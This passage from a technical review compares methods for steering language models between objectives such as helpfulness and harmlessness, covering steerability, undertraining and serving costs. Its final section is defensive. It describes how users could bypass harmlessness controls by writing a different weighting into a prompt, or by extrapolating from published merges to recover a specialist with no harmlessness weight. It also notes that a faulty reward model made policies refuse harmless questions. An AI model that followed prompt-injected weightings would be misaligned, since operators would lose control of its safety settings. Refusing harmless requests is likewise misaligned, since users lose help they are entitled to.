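| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.11, 1.68 | 0.42, 1.21 | 0.57, 0.45 | 0.78, 0.56 |
| Mathematics and instructions: Olmo 3 7B | 0.57, 0.49 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.28, 0.21 | 0.67, 0.56 |
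| Qwen3-4B | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.29, 0.11 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.25, 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.48, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.26 |
| Rewriting comments: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.05 |

Stating the weighting in the prompt gave users very little control. On Qwen3.5-9B, prompting moved average helpfulness by 0.300 points across the full range of weightings, while LambdaMix moved it by 1.931. The difference was smaller on the other two Qwen models, and on Qwen3.6-27B prompting covered almost three quarters of LambdaMix's range in harmlessness.

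The number of reversals shows that some conditioned baselines hardly followed the weighting. If the results for the eleven weightings were in random order, the ten steps between them would include five reversals on average. For helpfulness on Qwen3.5-9B, Panacea had five reversals, MOC six and PRISM seven. The prompted policy had three and LambdaMix one.

A wide span can also come from very poor results at one end. On mathematics with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE's accuracy covered a wider range than LambdaMix's, but Karouzos and Aletras found that the extra range was at the low end. LambdaMix kept more of its accuracy when the user put most of the weight on following instructions.

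As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, LambdaMix's accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B rose from 47 to 95 per cent and its compliance with instructions fell from 98 to 75 per cent. Some of that change probably reflects conflicting formats rather than differences in mathematical ability, because an answer counts as correct only if it is inside a complete pair of answer tags, while the instructions can require the whole response to be JSON or to stay under 40 words.

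Wang and colleagues had already found that prompting improved rewards more than it improved control. It usually beat soups on rewards, but its results were bunched together and took 60,000 training steps to spread out. On one pair of rewards, its results collapsed to a single point with a 60-million-parameter T5 but spread out much better with a 770-million-parameter one.

The automated evaluation tested control more directly. For each of 2,000 news articles, each method produced one summary with 80 per cent of the weight on support from the article and another with 80 per cent on quality. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged which method's first summary was more concise and which method's second summary was better. It made each judgement twice, swapping the order of the summaries the second time. A method won an article if Gemini preferred both of its summaries in both orders, or preferred one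 in both orders and was inconsistent about the other.

| CLP version | Win rate compared with prompting | Win rate compared with rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.6% higher | 4.9% higher |
| Attention | 16.5% higher | 9.5% higher |
| Logit | About the same | 3.1% lower |

Soups were harder to beat than prompting in this evaluation, even though prompting had the better rewards. Prompting is thus another example of how a method can have a good front but respond weakly to the user. The evaluation was indirect, because Gemini judged conciseness instead of checking whether the article supported the summary. Wang and colleagues chose conciseness because their reward for support tends to favour short summaries.

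### Why prompting worked for MAESTRO

MAESTRO also puts the weighting in the prompt, but it covered the front better than soups did. Model size can't explain this, because MAESTRO's model, LLaMA-2-7B, is smaller than two of the models on which prompting did badly in the LambdaMix study. The number of training responses doesn't explain it either, since both policies learned from roughly 30,000.

One likely reason is the wording of the prompt. MAESTRO did worse at the extremes without its descriptions of the objectives. The prompted policy in the LambdaMix study had no such descriptions, only labels such as "pku_harmlessness", "ifeval_constraint" and "synthpai_utility", each followed by a number.

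The policies also learned at different speeds. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and trained on each batch of responses four times, while Karouzos and Aletras used 10⁻⁶ and used each response for one update. If a prompted policy first improves at every weighting and only later learns to respond differently to each one, a short or slow training run would end before that happens.

These studies don't settle whether the weighting should go in the prompt or in the parameters, because the strongest versions of the two approaches haven't been compared. Lee and colleagues tested Panacea but not CLP. Karouzos and Aletras tested only the prompt-based version of CLP, which Wang and colleagues had already found less steerable than the parameter-based versions.

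### Signs of undertraining

The LambdaMix results conflict with the other two studies on whether a model given a mixed weighting can outscore specialists on their own objectives. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with a weighting of (0.4, 0.6) scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness. No baseline reached either score at any weighting, not even the specialists trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness.

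A fully trained specialist should be very hard to beat on its own objective. Each specialist also had as many updates and responses as LambdaMix, which had to learn both objectives. The most plausible explanation is that 500 updates weren't enough for the specialists. Undertraining would also weaken the soups and HoE, because Karouzos and Aletras built them from the same kind of specialist.

Other results are similar. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B has a hypervolume of 0.685 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Panacea reached 0.691, PRISM 0.696 and MOC 0.710, so training barely improved on the starting model. On Qwen3-4B, PRISM and MOC had lower hypervolumes than the untrained model.

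Task arithmetic is a merging method that adds the two specialists' parameter changes with coefficients that don't have to sum to 1. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 pairs of coefficients, and on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B only one result was non-dominated. The best pair was probably the one that applied both changes in full. If so, moving further from the starting model still improved both objectives, and the specialists hadn't yet reached the point where the objectives conflict.

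The ablation described earlier shows how much this could matter. With the adapter mixture and reward weights both fixed throughout training, LambdaMix still had a hypervolume of 0.820. This version is nearly an ordinary GDPO model trained for equal weights, except that it has two adapters instead of one, but the whole set of five GDPO models reached only 0.741. About 60 per cent of LambdaMix's lead over that set therefore remains without varying the weighting during training, so that part can't come from conditioning.

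The adapters' initial values are one possible cause. LambdaMix initializes its A matrices with random values between about −0.35 and 0.35. In PEFT, the adapter library that Karouzos and Aletras used, the default range for a layer with 4,096 inputs is about −0.016 to 0.016. AdamW's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so an early step on B changes the network far more when A is larger. This explanation is uncertain because Karouzos and Aletras give initial values for only one baseline, Panacea, whose factors start with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training the baselines with several learning rates would help test it.

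The comparison of LambdaMix with its own ablations is more reliable because those versions share initial values and training settings. It provides good evidence that varying the mixture and reward weights together makes a model steerable, but much less evidence about how a steerable model compares with fully trained specialists.

HoE's lead on Olmo 3 7B is also hard to interpret. Karouzos and Aletras say they built the merged models from the GDPO specialists trained at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so interpolation at those two weightings gives back the specialists themselves. The interpolated models' average helpfulness never fell as the weight on helpfulness increased, and it rose by 2.95 points overall. The GDPO models include the same two specialists, so their average helpfulness should span at least 2.95 points, but the reported span is only 0.53. HoE and the merged models may have used better-trained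 specialists than the ones reported separately.

### Baselines in other researchers' hands

Researchers often get worse results from a method than its developers, who know how to make it work. MOC's developers, He and colleagues, reported that it beat both soups and RiC and that its results were ordered almost perfectly by weighting. In the LambdaMix study, MOC lost to soups on every task and model, and the order of its results was close to random. The LambdaMix version of MOC used group-relative estimates in place of PPO's and halved the tolerance for mismatches between rewards and weights. The models and training settings also differed, so it isn't clear which change caused the poor results.

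RiC's ranking also differs between studies. He et al. found that it had a somewhat higher hypervolume than rewarded soups on two pairs of assistant objectives, while Lee et al. found that it had a lower hypervolume on both of their pairs. Both teams used LLaMA-2-7B, but with different prompts.

Lee and colleagues took more care over some baselines than others. They rewrote Panacea for their own training code, tried three learning rates and chose the one that did best on separate validation data. They also compared MAESTRO with Bone Soups at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better Pareto front at each one.

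However, they ran Bone Soups without its final step, which moves the merged model further from its starting point. They omitted it because the published code tunes the step's size on data that overlaps with the training set. Xie and colleagues reported that the step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, so Bone Soups might have come closer to MAESTRO with the step included and properly tuned.

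Bone Soups was also sensitive to how the specialists' objectives are mixed. Lee and colleagues put 70 per cent of each specialist's weight on one objective. The front collapsed at 60 per cent, which they describe as the value recommended by Xie and colleagues. This may be because extreme requests need large negative coefficients at that setting.

The MAESTRO study repeated its runs, and the standard deviation of hypervolume was between 1 and 11 per cent of the average, depending on the method and task. Karouzos and Aletras report one result for each method. HoE's leads on Olmo 3 7B are about 3 and 5 per cent, and LambdaMix's lead over task arithmetic, the best baseline for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3-4B, is 3.5 per cent. Another run might reverse leads this small.

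Wang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from their test scores, but neither 2026 study does. A method in these studies can therefore score better just by drifting further from the reference model. This matters most for LambdaMix, if its adapters did move the model further than the baselines' adapters in the same number of updates.

### Unfamiliar scorers and human judges

A policy can learn the quirks of the reward models used to train it, and then score higher because of those quirks when tested with the same models. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training.

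MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both assistant datasets, while RiC's front collapsed. RiC learns to reproduce responses that received particular scores, so it depends heavily on the models that assigned those scores. The BeaverTails result is easier to interpret, because on the other dataset, training with the original harmlessness scorer had made every method refuse some harmless questions. Lee and colleagues report these results only as plots, without hypervolumes.

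On the mathematics task, simple rules score both objectives. LambdaMix's lead over soups there was between 0.06 and 0.13 on the three Qwen models, about as large as on helpfulness and harmlessness, so its advantage doesn't depend on exploiting a learned scorer. The concern about undertrained specialists still applies. On the rewriting task, the same language model scored privacy in training and in testing, and Karouzos and Aletras caution that these scores don't establish that a rewritten comment protects its writer.

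None of the three studies used human judges. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that new applications would probably need human evaluation. The main human evidence is still from Jang and colleagues, whose crowdworkers preferred a prompted policy to personalized soups. That experiment had no intermediate weightings, so it doesn't show whether people notice or value the finer steps that hypervolume and span measure.

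Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO on objectives it hadn't been trained for. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, and did the reverse with a second policy. The transferred policies covered most of a front. Their scores ranged four to five times as widely as those of the same model before reinforcement learning, given the same prompts.

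A pair of specialists couldn't do this without a new specialist for the missing objective. But both pairs include helpfulness, and both may depend partly on length. The helpfulness description includes thorough detail, the humour scorer gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, and refusals are usually short. A policy that learned to give longer answers when helpfulness has more weight could therefore do fairly well on either pair.

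### Conditioned policies against decoding mixtures

Neither 2026 study tested MOD, which usually beat soups in Shi and colleagues' tests, so MAESTRO's lead over soups doesn't imply a lead over MOD.

Wang and colleagues compared CLP with a decoding mixture in a simpler setting, where the reward is fixed and the user sets only the strength of the KL penalty. Their baseline, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), mixes the logits of the reference model with those of a model trained at the weakest penalty. If the trained model is optimal, the exact solution given earlier implies that this mixture produces the best policy for any stronger penalty.

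The full and attention versions of CLP traded reward against drift about as well as DeRa, moving smoothly from the reference model to the most heavily trained one. The logit version did not trade them off evenly. So averaging parameters can match a decoding mixture even where the theory favours the mixture. But the experiment used only one reward and one specialist, so it did not test the hard case, in which two specialists almost never produce the best compromise.

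The LambdaMix study compared LambdaMix with PRISM, which mixes the predictions of jointly trained policies. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume on every task and model. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, it reached 0.874 and PRISM reached 0.696. But PRISM had hardly improved on the untrained model there, so the result is weak evidence about mixing predictions in general.

PARM remains the most useful comparison with MOD. Its single conditioned guide beat MOD in Lin and colleagues' tests, but PARM also mixes predictions during decoding. The result therefore supports joint training over separate specialists, but it doesn't show that combining objectives in a model's parameters is better than combining them in its predictions.

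### Three or more objectives

There is less evidence for more than two objectives. All of LambdaMix's experiments use two. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together and found that it covered a wider region than either kind of soup or RiC. They show this in a plot but don't report a hypervolume, and they don't claim wider coverage than Panacea.

They tested 13 weightings, the same number that Wang and colleagues used for three rewards. Covering the range in steps of 0.1 would require 66, so large parts of the front could be missing without affecting the results. Lin and colleagues sampled the front more densely in their three-objective test of PARM, using 36 weightings.

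Li and colleagues tested HoE on five objectives at only two weightings, which is enough to compare scores at those points but not to measure how much of the Pareto front HoE covers.

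## Training, storage and serving costs

Training one conditioned policy can take less than half the compute that two specialists need, but only if it gets no more updates than a single specialist. Storage matters little when the trained parts are adapters. Serving costs depend on how many users want different weightings at the same time.

### Training

Lee and colleagues compared training times on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness. Every method trained adapters on LLaMA-2-7B using 80 GB A100 GPUs. The last column shows the total divided by the number of runs.

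| Method | Training runs | GPU hours | GPU hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 | at least 9.39 |
| RiC | One model, several stages | 20.12 | |
| Panacea | One model, extra training | 20.37 | |
| Per-weighting training | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |

A run takes about nine GPU hours whether it trains a specialist, a model for one weighting or MAESTRO's conditioned policy. MAESTRO therefore saves GPU time almost entirely by needing fewer runs. RiC and Panacea also produce a single model, but they took slightly more GPU time to train than rewarded soups because of their extra stages or epochs.

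These totals seem to exclude the search for good settings, which can cancel out the saving in GPU hours. A developer who tries three concentrations for the distribution of weightings, at nine hours each, uses about 27 GPU hours, while two specialists take 18.53. MAESTRO's adversary is meant to remove that search, although the developer still has to set its step size.

In two other studies, the conditioned policy took about as much training as all the specialists combined. Wang and colleagues trained CLP for 30,000 steps and divided the same number among the specialists, so each got 15,000 steps with two rewards and 10,000 with three. Gupta and colleagues also matched the totals for MO-ODPO. In both studies, the conditioned policies reached better compromises than the soups.

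### Does the run have to grow with the number of objectives?

Each added objective requires another training run for a soup. A conditioned policy still needs only one run, but that run may have to be longer because the model has more trade-offs to learn and each reward gets less weight on average, only a tenth with ten objectives. One more reward model must also score each response. Lee and colleagues mention C-MORL, a reinforcement learning method from outside language models. Its developers train a population of policies because they think conditioning scales poorly as the number of preference dimensions grows.

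The little evidence available comes from experiments that went from two objectives to three without lengthening training. Wang and colleagues used 30,000 steps in both cases, and CLP still beat soups at the intermediate weightings. MAESTRO was trained for one epoch in both cases. Neither team reports a longer run with three objectives, so it's unclear how much more training would have improved performance.

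Training a model to condition on even two objectives may take more steps than it was given. MAESTRO improved when Lee and colleagues weakened its KL penalty, which they read as a sign that the model hadn't fully learned to condition on the weighting within its training budget. The amount of training needed also depends on how the weighting enters the model. In the CLP study, the prompted policy needed far more steps than full CLP before it responded to the weighting.

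At about nine GPU hours per run, training three specialists would take about 28 hours, and training a separate model for each of the 66 weightings in steps of 0.1 would take about 610. A conditioned run could therefore take three times as long as it does now before it used as much compute as training the three specialists for a soup, and it would still use far less than the 66 separate models.

### Storage

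Karouzos and Aletras counted training runs, generated responses and stored adapter parameters for Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives. They didn't measure elapsed time.

| Method | Runs | Responses generated in training | Adapter parameters | Weightings served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
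| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Per-weighting training | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

LambdaMix needs half as much training as a two-specialist soup but the same amount of storage, because both keep one adapter per objective. A prompted policy keeps one adapter regardless of the number of objectives. Adapter storage is small compared with the base model. At two bytes per parameter, the five separately trained adapters take up about 66 megabytes, while the base model takes up about 18 gigabytes.

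Storage is a bigger concern for methods that copy whole layers. The full version of CLP keeps a copy of every parameter for each objective, so a seven-billion-parameter model with three objectives grows by 14 billion parameters to 21 billion. Wang and colleagues report that the attention-only version has 20 per cent of the full version's memory overhead. If the copied layers hold a fifth of the parameters, the model has 5.6 billion shared parameters and three copies of 1.4 billion, or 9.8 billion in total. That is 2.8 billion, or 40 per cent, more than the original model.

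If users can also set the strength of the KL penalty, the developer needs the reference model's values for the copied layers as well. That adds another 1.4 billion parameters to the attention-only version and 7 billion to the full one.

### The price of running several models

A decoding mixture has to run every specialist for every token. Wang and colleagues measured this overhead with DeRa, the two-model mixture that Tianlin Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 to adjust the strength of the KL penalty after training.

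DeRa mixes the reference model with one trained at the weakest penalty, β_min. For a stronger penalty β, it shrinks the difference between their logits in proportion:

z_β = z_ref + (β_min/β)(z_trained − z_ref)

Suppose a token has a logit of 1 in the reference model and 3 in the model trained with the weakest penalty. For a penalty four times as strong, DeRa gives the token a logit of 1 + (3 − 1)/4 = 1.5. Like MOD, DeRa is an approximation because it applies a result about whole responses to one token at a time.

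When Wang and colleagues timed both methods on 1,000 prompts, DeRa took nearly twice as long as CLP. CLP averages its parameters once, before generation starts, and then runs a single network. Running DeRa's two models on separate processors could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

MOD's computing needs should scale the same way, so three specialists would need about three times as much as one. With penalties other than the usual KL penalty, the reference model generally doesn't cancel out of MOD's formula, so the decoder has to run that model too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that loading several models takes more memory, and they address this by using adapters or spreading the models over several machines.

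Guiding a large model with a small one takes much less computation. In the PARM experiments, a seven-billion-parameter guide steered a 65-billion-parameter model. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, the guide adds about 11 per cent to the computation for each token. GenARM, which uses a separate guide for each of two objectives, adds about 22 per cent.

### Serving many weightings at once

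Servers usually process many users' requests in one batch, so that they read each parameter from memory once for the whole batch. When the weighting is in the prompt, a batch can include requests with any number of different weightings. This is also true of a decoding mixture, because every request runs through the same specialists and only the final mixing of logits differs.

Fully averaged parameters are less convenient to serve because each weighting produces a different network, so two users with different weightings can't share a batch in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in training, so they drew one weighting for each batch instead of one for each prompt.

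Adapters largely avoid this problem. A layer with input h can compute

W₀h + w₁B₁A₁h + w₂B₂A₂h + w₃B₃A₃h

and use each user's own weighting to scale the last three terms. This gives the same output as averaging the products first, and the batch shares the large matrix W₀. For a fixed weighting, Karouzos and Aletras point out, an operator can instead merge the adapters into the base model. This removes the small extra computation, but the merged model serves only that weighting.

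Suppose a service has a seven-billion-parameter model, three objectives and 1,000 users, each with a different weighting. At two bytes per parameter, a full copy of the model takes 14 gigabytes and an adapter with 20 million parameters takes 0.04 gigabytes. The third column lists how much data the server must read from memory to generate one more token for every user, assuming that all compatible requests fit in one batch.

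| Approach | Stored, full copies | Read per token, full copies | Stored, adapters | Network passes per user and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting in the prompt | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14.04 GB | 1 |
| Averaged specialists | 42 GB | 14,000 GB | 14.12 GB | 1 |
| Decoding mixture | 42 GB | 42 GB | 14.12 GB | 3 |
| A separate model for each user | 14,000 GB | 14,000 GB | 54 GB | 1 |

With full copies, the soup takes little storage but is inefficient to serve to so many different users, because the server has to run 1,000 different averaged networks. The decoding mixture does three times the computing but reads far less data, so it could be the more efficient of the two here. With a single user, the soup is clearly more efficient, because it reads 14 gigabytes per token while the mixture reads 42.

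To create an averaged network, the server reads 42 gigabytes and writes 14, about the same memory traffic as generating four tokens for one user. The greater inefficiency is that users with different weightings can't share a batch. An operator could let more users share a network by rounding each request to the nearest of the 66 weightings in steps of 0.1, but keeping all 66 networks ready would take 924 gigabytes.

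Adapters remove most of these differences. The base model and 1,000 separately trained adapters need only 54 gigabytes, although training the adapters at nine GPU hours each would take over 9,000 GPU hours. The decoding mixture still needs three passes and must store three sets of intermediate results for every conversation, which can take a lot of memory when conversations are long.

A prompted policy needs a little more computation because the server has to process the extra text. Wang and colleagues repeated each weight five times in the prompt because this helped the model respond to it. MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective. Servers can often reuse the computation for an opening that many prompts share, but MAESTRO puts the weighting before the descriptions, so the server would have to process the descriptions again for every new weighting.

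### Adding or replacing an objective

A developer adds an objective to a rewarded soup by training one more specialist, without retraining the others. Jang and colleagues did this when they added two styles to their personalized soups, whereas their prompted policy needed retraining on all the combinations.

Adding an objective to a conditioned policy requires further training with all the reward models. A weighting such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) requires scores for the two old objectives as well as the new one, and training on the new reward alone could make the model worse on the old ones. MAESTRO partly succeeded on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on, which suggests that describing a new objective in the prompt may sometimes be a useful stopgap.

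Adding a specialist to a soup doesn't necessarily take less computing than retraining a conditioned policy. In the MAESTRO study, training one specialist took about 9.3 GPU hours, and training the whole conditioned policy took 8.95. If adding an objective doesn't increase the GPU hours the conditioned policy needs, retraining it takes no more computing than training a new specialist. The same comparison applies when a developer replaces a faulty reward model, such as the harmlessness scorer that rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt. If the GPU hours have to grow in proportion to the number of objectives, retraining for three objectives instead of two would take about 13, compared with about nine for one new specialist.

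Specialists have a clearer advantage when different organisations own the reward models or the training data. Shi and colleagues designed MOD for a developer who has the specialists but can't access their rewards. Reusing existing models can also save nearly all the training. Lee and colleagues note that HoE starts from already trained models, so its low training cost excludes the cost of training them.

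What a developer can reuse depends on how the specialists fit together:

| Approach | What the models must share |
|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | Architecture and starting model |
| Decoding mixture | Tokenizer |
| Conditioned policy | No separate specialists to match, but all the rewards must be available in training |

Averaging models combines their corresponding parameters, which only makes sense if those parameters have similar functions in every model. Rame and colleagues trained their own specialists and used the same settings for all those they averaged together. Averaging models that other people fine-tuned from the same starting point should also be possible, but this is an inference, and different training settings could leave the models too far apart to average.

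A decoding mixture adds the models' scores for each token, so the models have to divide text the same way. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and another splits it into "un" and "happy", the decoder has no matching scores to combine. The models can otherwise differ widely. Shi and colleagues combined existing models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whereas parameter averaging can't combine models of different sizes.

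Replacing the base model is more disruptive because it requires retraining all of a soup's specialists or repeating a conditioned policy's training run. Small guides could be an exception, because they leave the base model frozen and may work with a new one that uses the same tokenizer.

### Barring unwanted weightings

A control that lets users trade harmlessness for helpfulness also lets them give harmlessness no weight. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where necessary, but don't describe how to do so. The measures below are inferences from how the methods work, and none of the experiments described here tested them.

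The simplest safeguard is a minimum weight. Suppose an operator requires at least 0.3 for harmlessness, and a user requests (0.8, 0, 0.2) for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The server can raise the second weight to 0.3 and scale the others to fill the remaining 0.7, which gives (0.56, 0.3, 0.14). It should also reject negative weights and weights above 1. With weights outside this range, MOD stayed fluent while its responses became more harmful, so an operator can't rely on such weights to produce unusable text.

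If the server applies the weighting to parameters or logits, nothing the user types can change the coefficients. A weighting in the prompt is less secure because the model reads it as text, and a user could include another one in the question. The operator could put the weighting after special markers, as MOC does, and remove those markers from users' messages, but the model might still follow a request for a different weighting written in ordinary words.

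Restricting the weightings in training gives more protection. For the prompted policy, the developer can draw a weighting as usual, multiply it by 0.7 and add 0.3 to the harmlessness weight. The model then never trains on a harmlessness weight below 0.3. It might still extrapolate if a prompt set that weight to zero, so the server should also check requests.

Combining specialists carries a different risk, because an ordinary soup or decoding mixture includes a specialist trained with no weight on harmlessness. Anyone who obtains that specialist's file can run it alone, even if the operator never does. A safer design would train specialists at the ends of the permitted range, which with two objectives would be (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 1) for helpfulness and harmlessness. An equal combination then corresponds to (0.35, 0.65), and any combination with non-negative coefficients stays within the permitted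 range.

These checks don't constrain someone who has the separate specialists or adapters and runs them privately. An operator who wants to publish a model could release only one merged version, at an acceptable weighting. Publishing two versions of a two-specialist soup would be riskier, because anyone who knew their weightings could recover both specialists by linear extrapolation.

A minimum weight also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. With half the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO still answered the question about hunting for fun, and LambdaMix's average scores sometimes moved against the requested weighting. Wang and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to produce harmful outputs, before anyone deploys such flexible models. If the weighting can vary continuously, testers would have to try weightings throughout the permitted range, because a model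 that is safe at both ends may not be safe in between.
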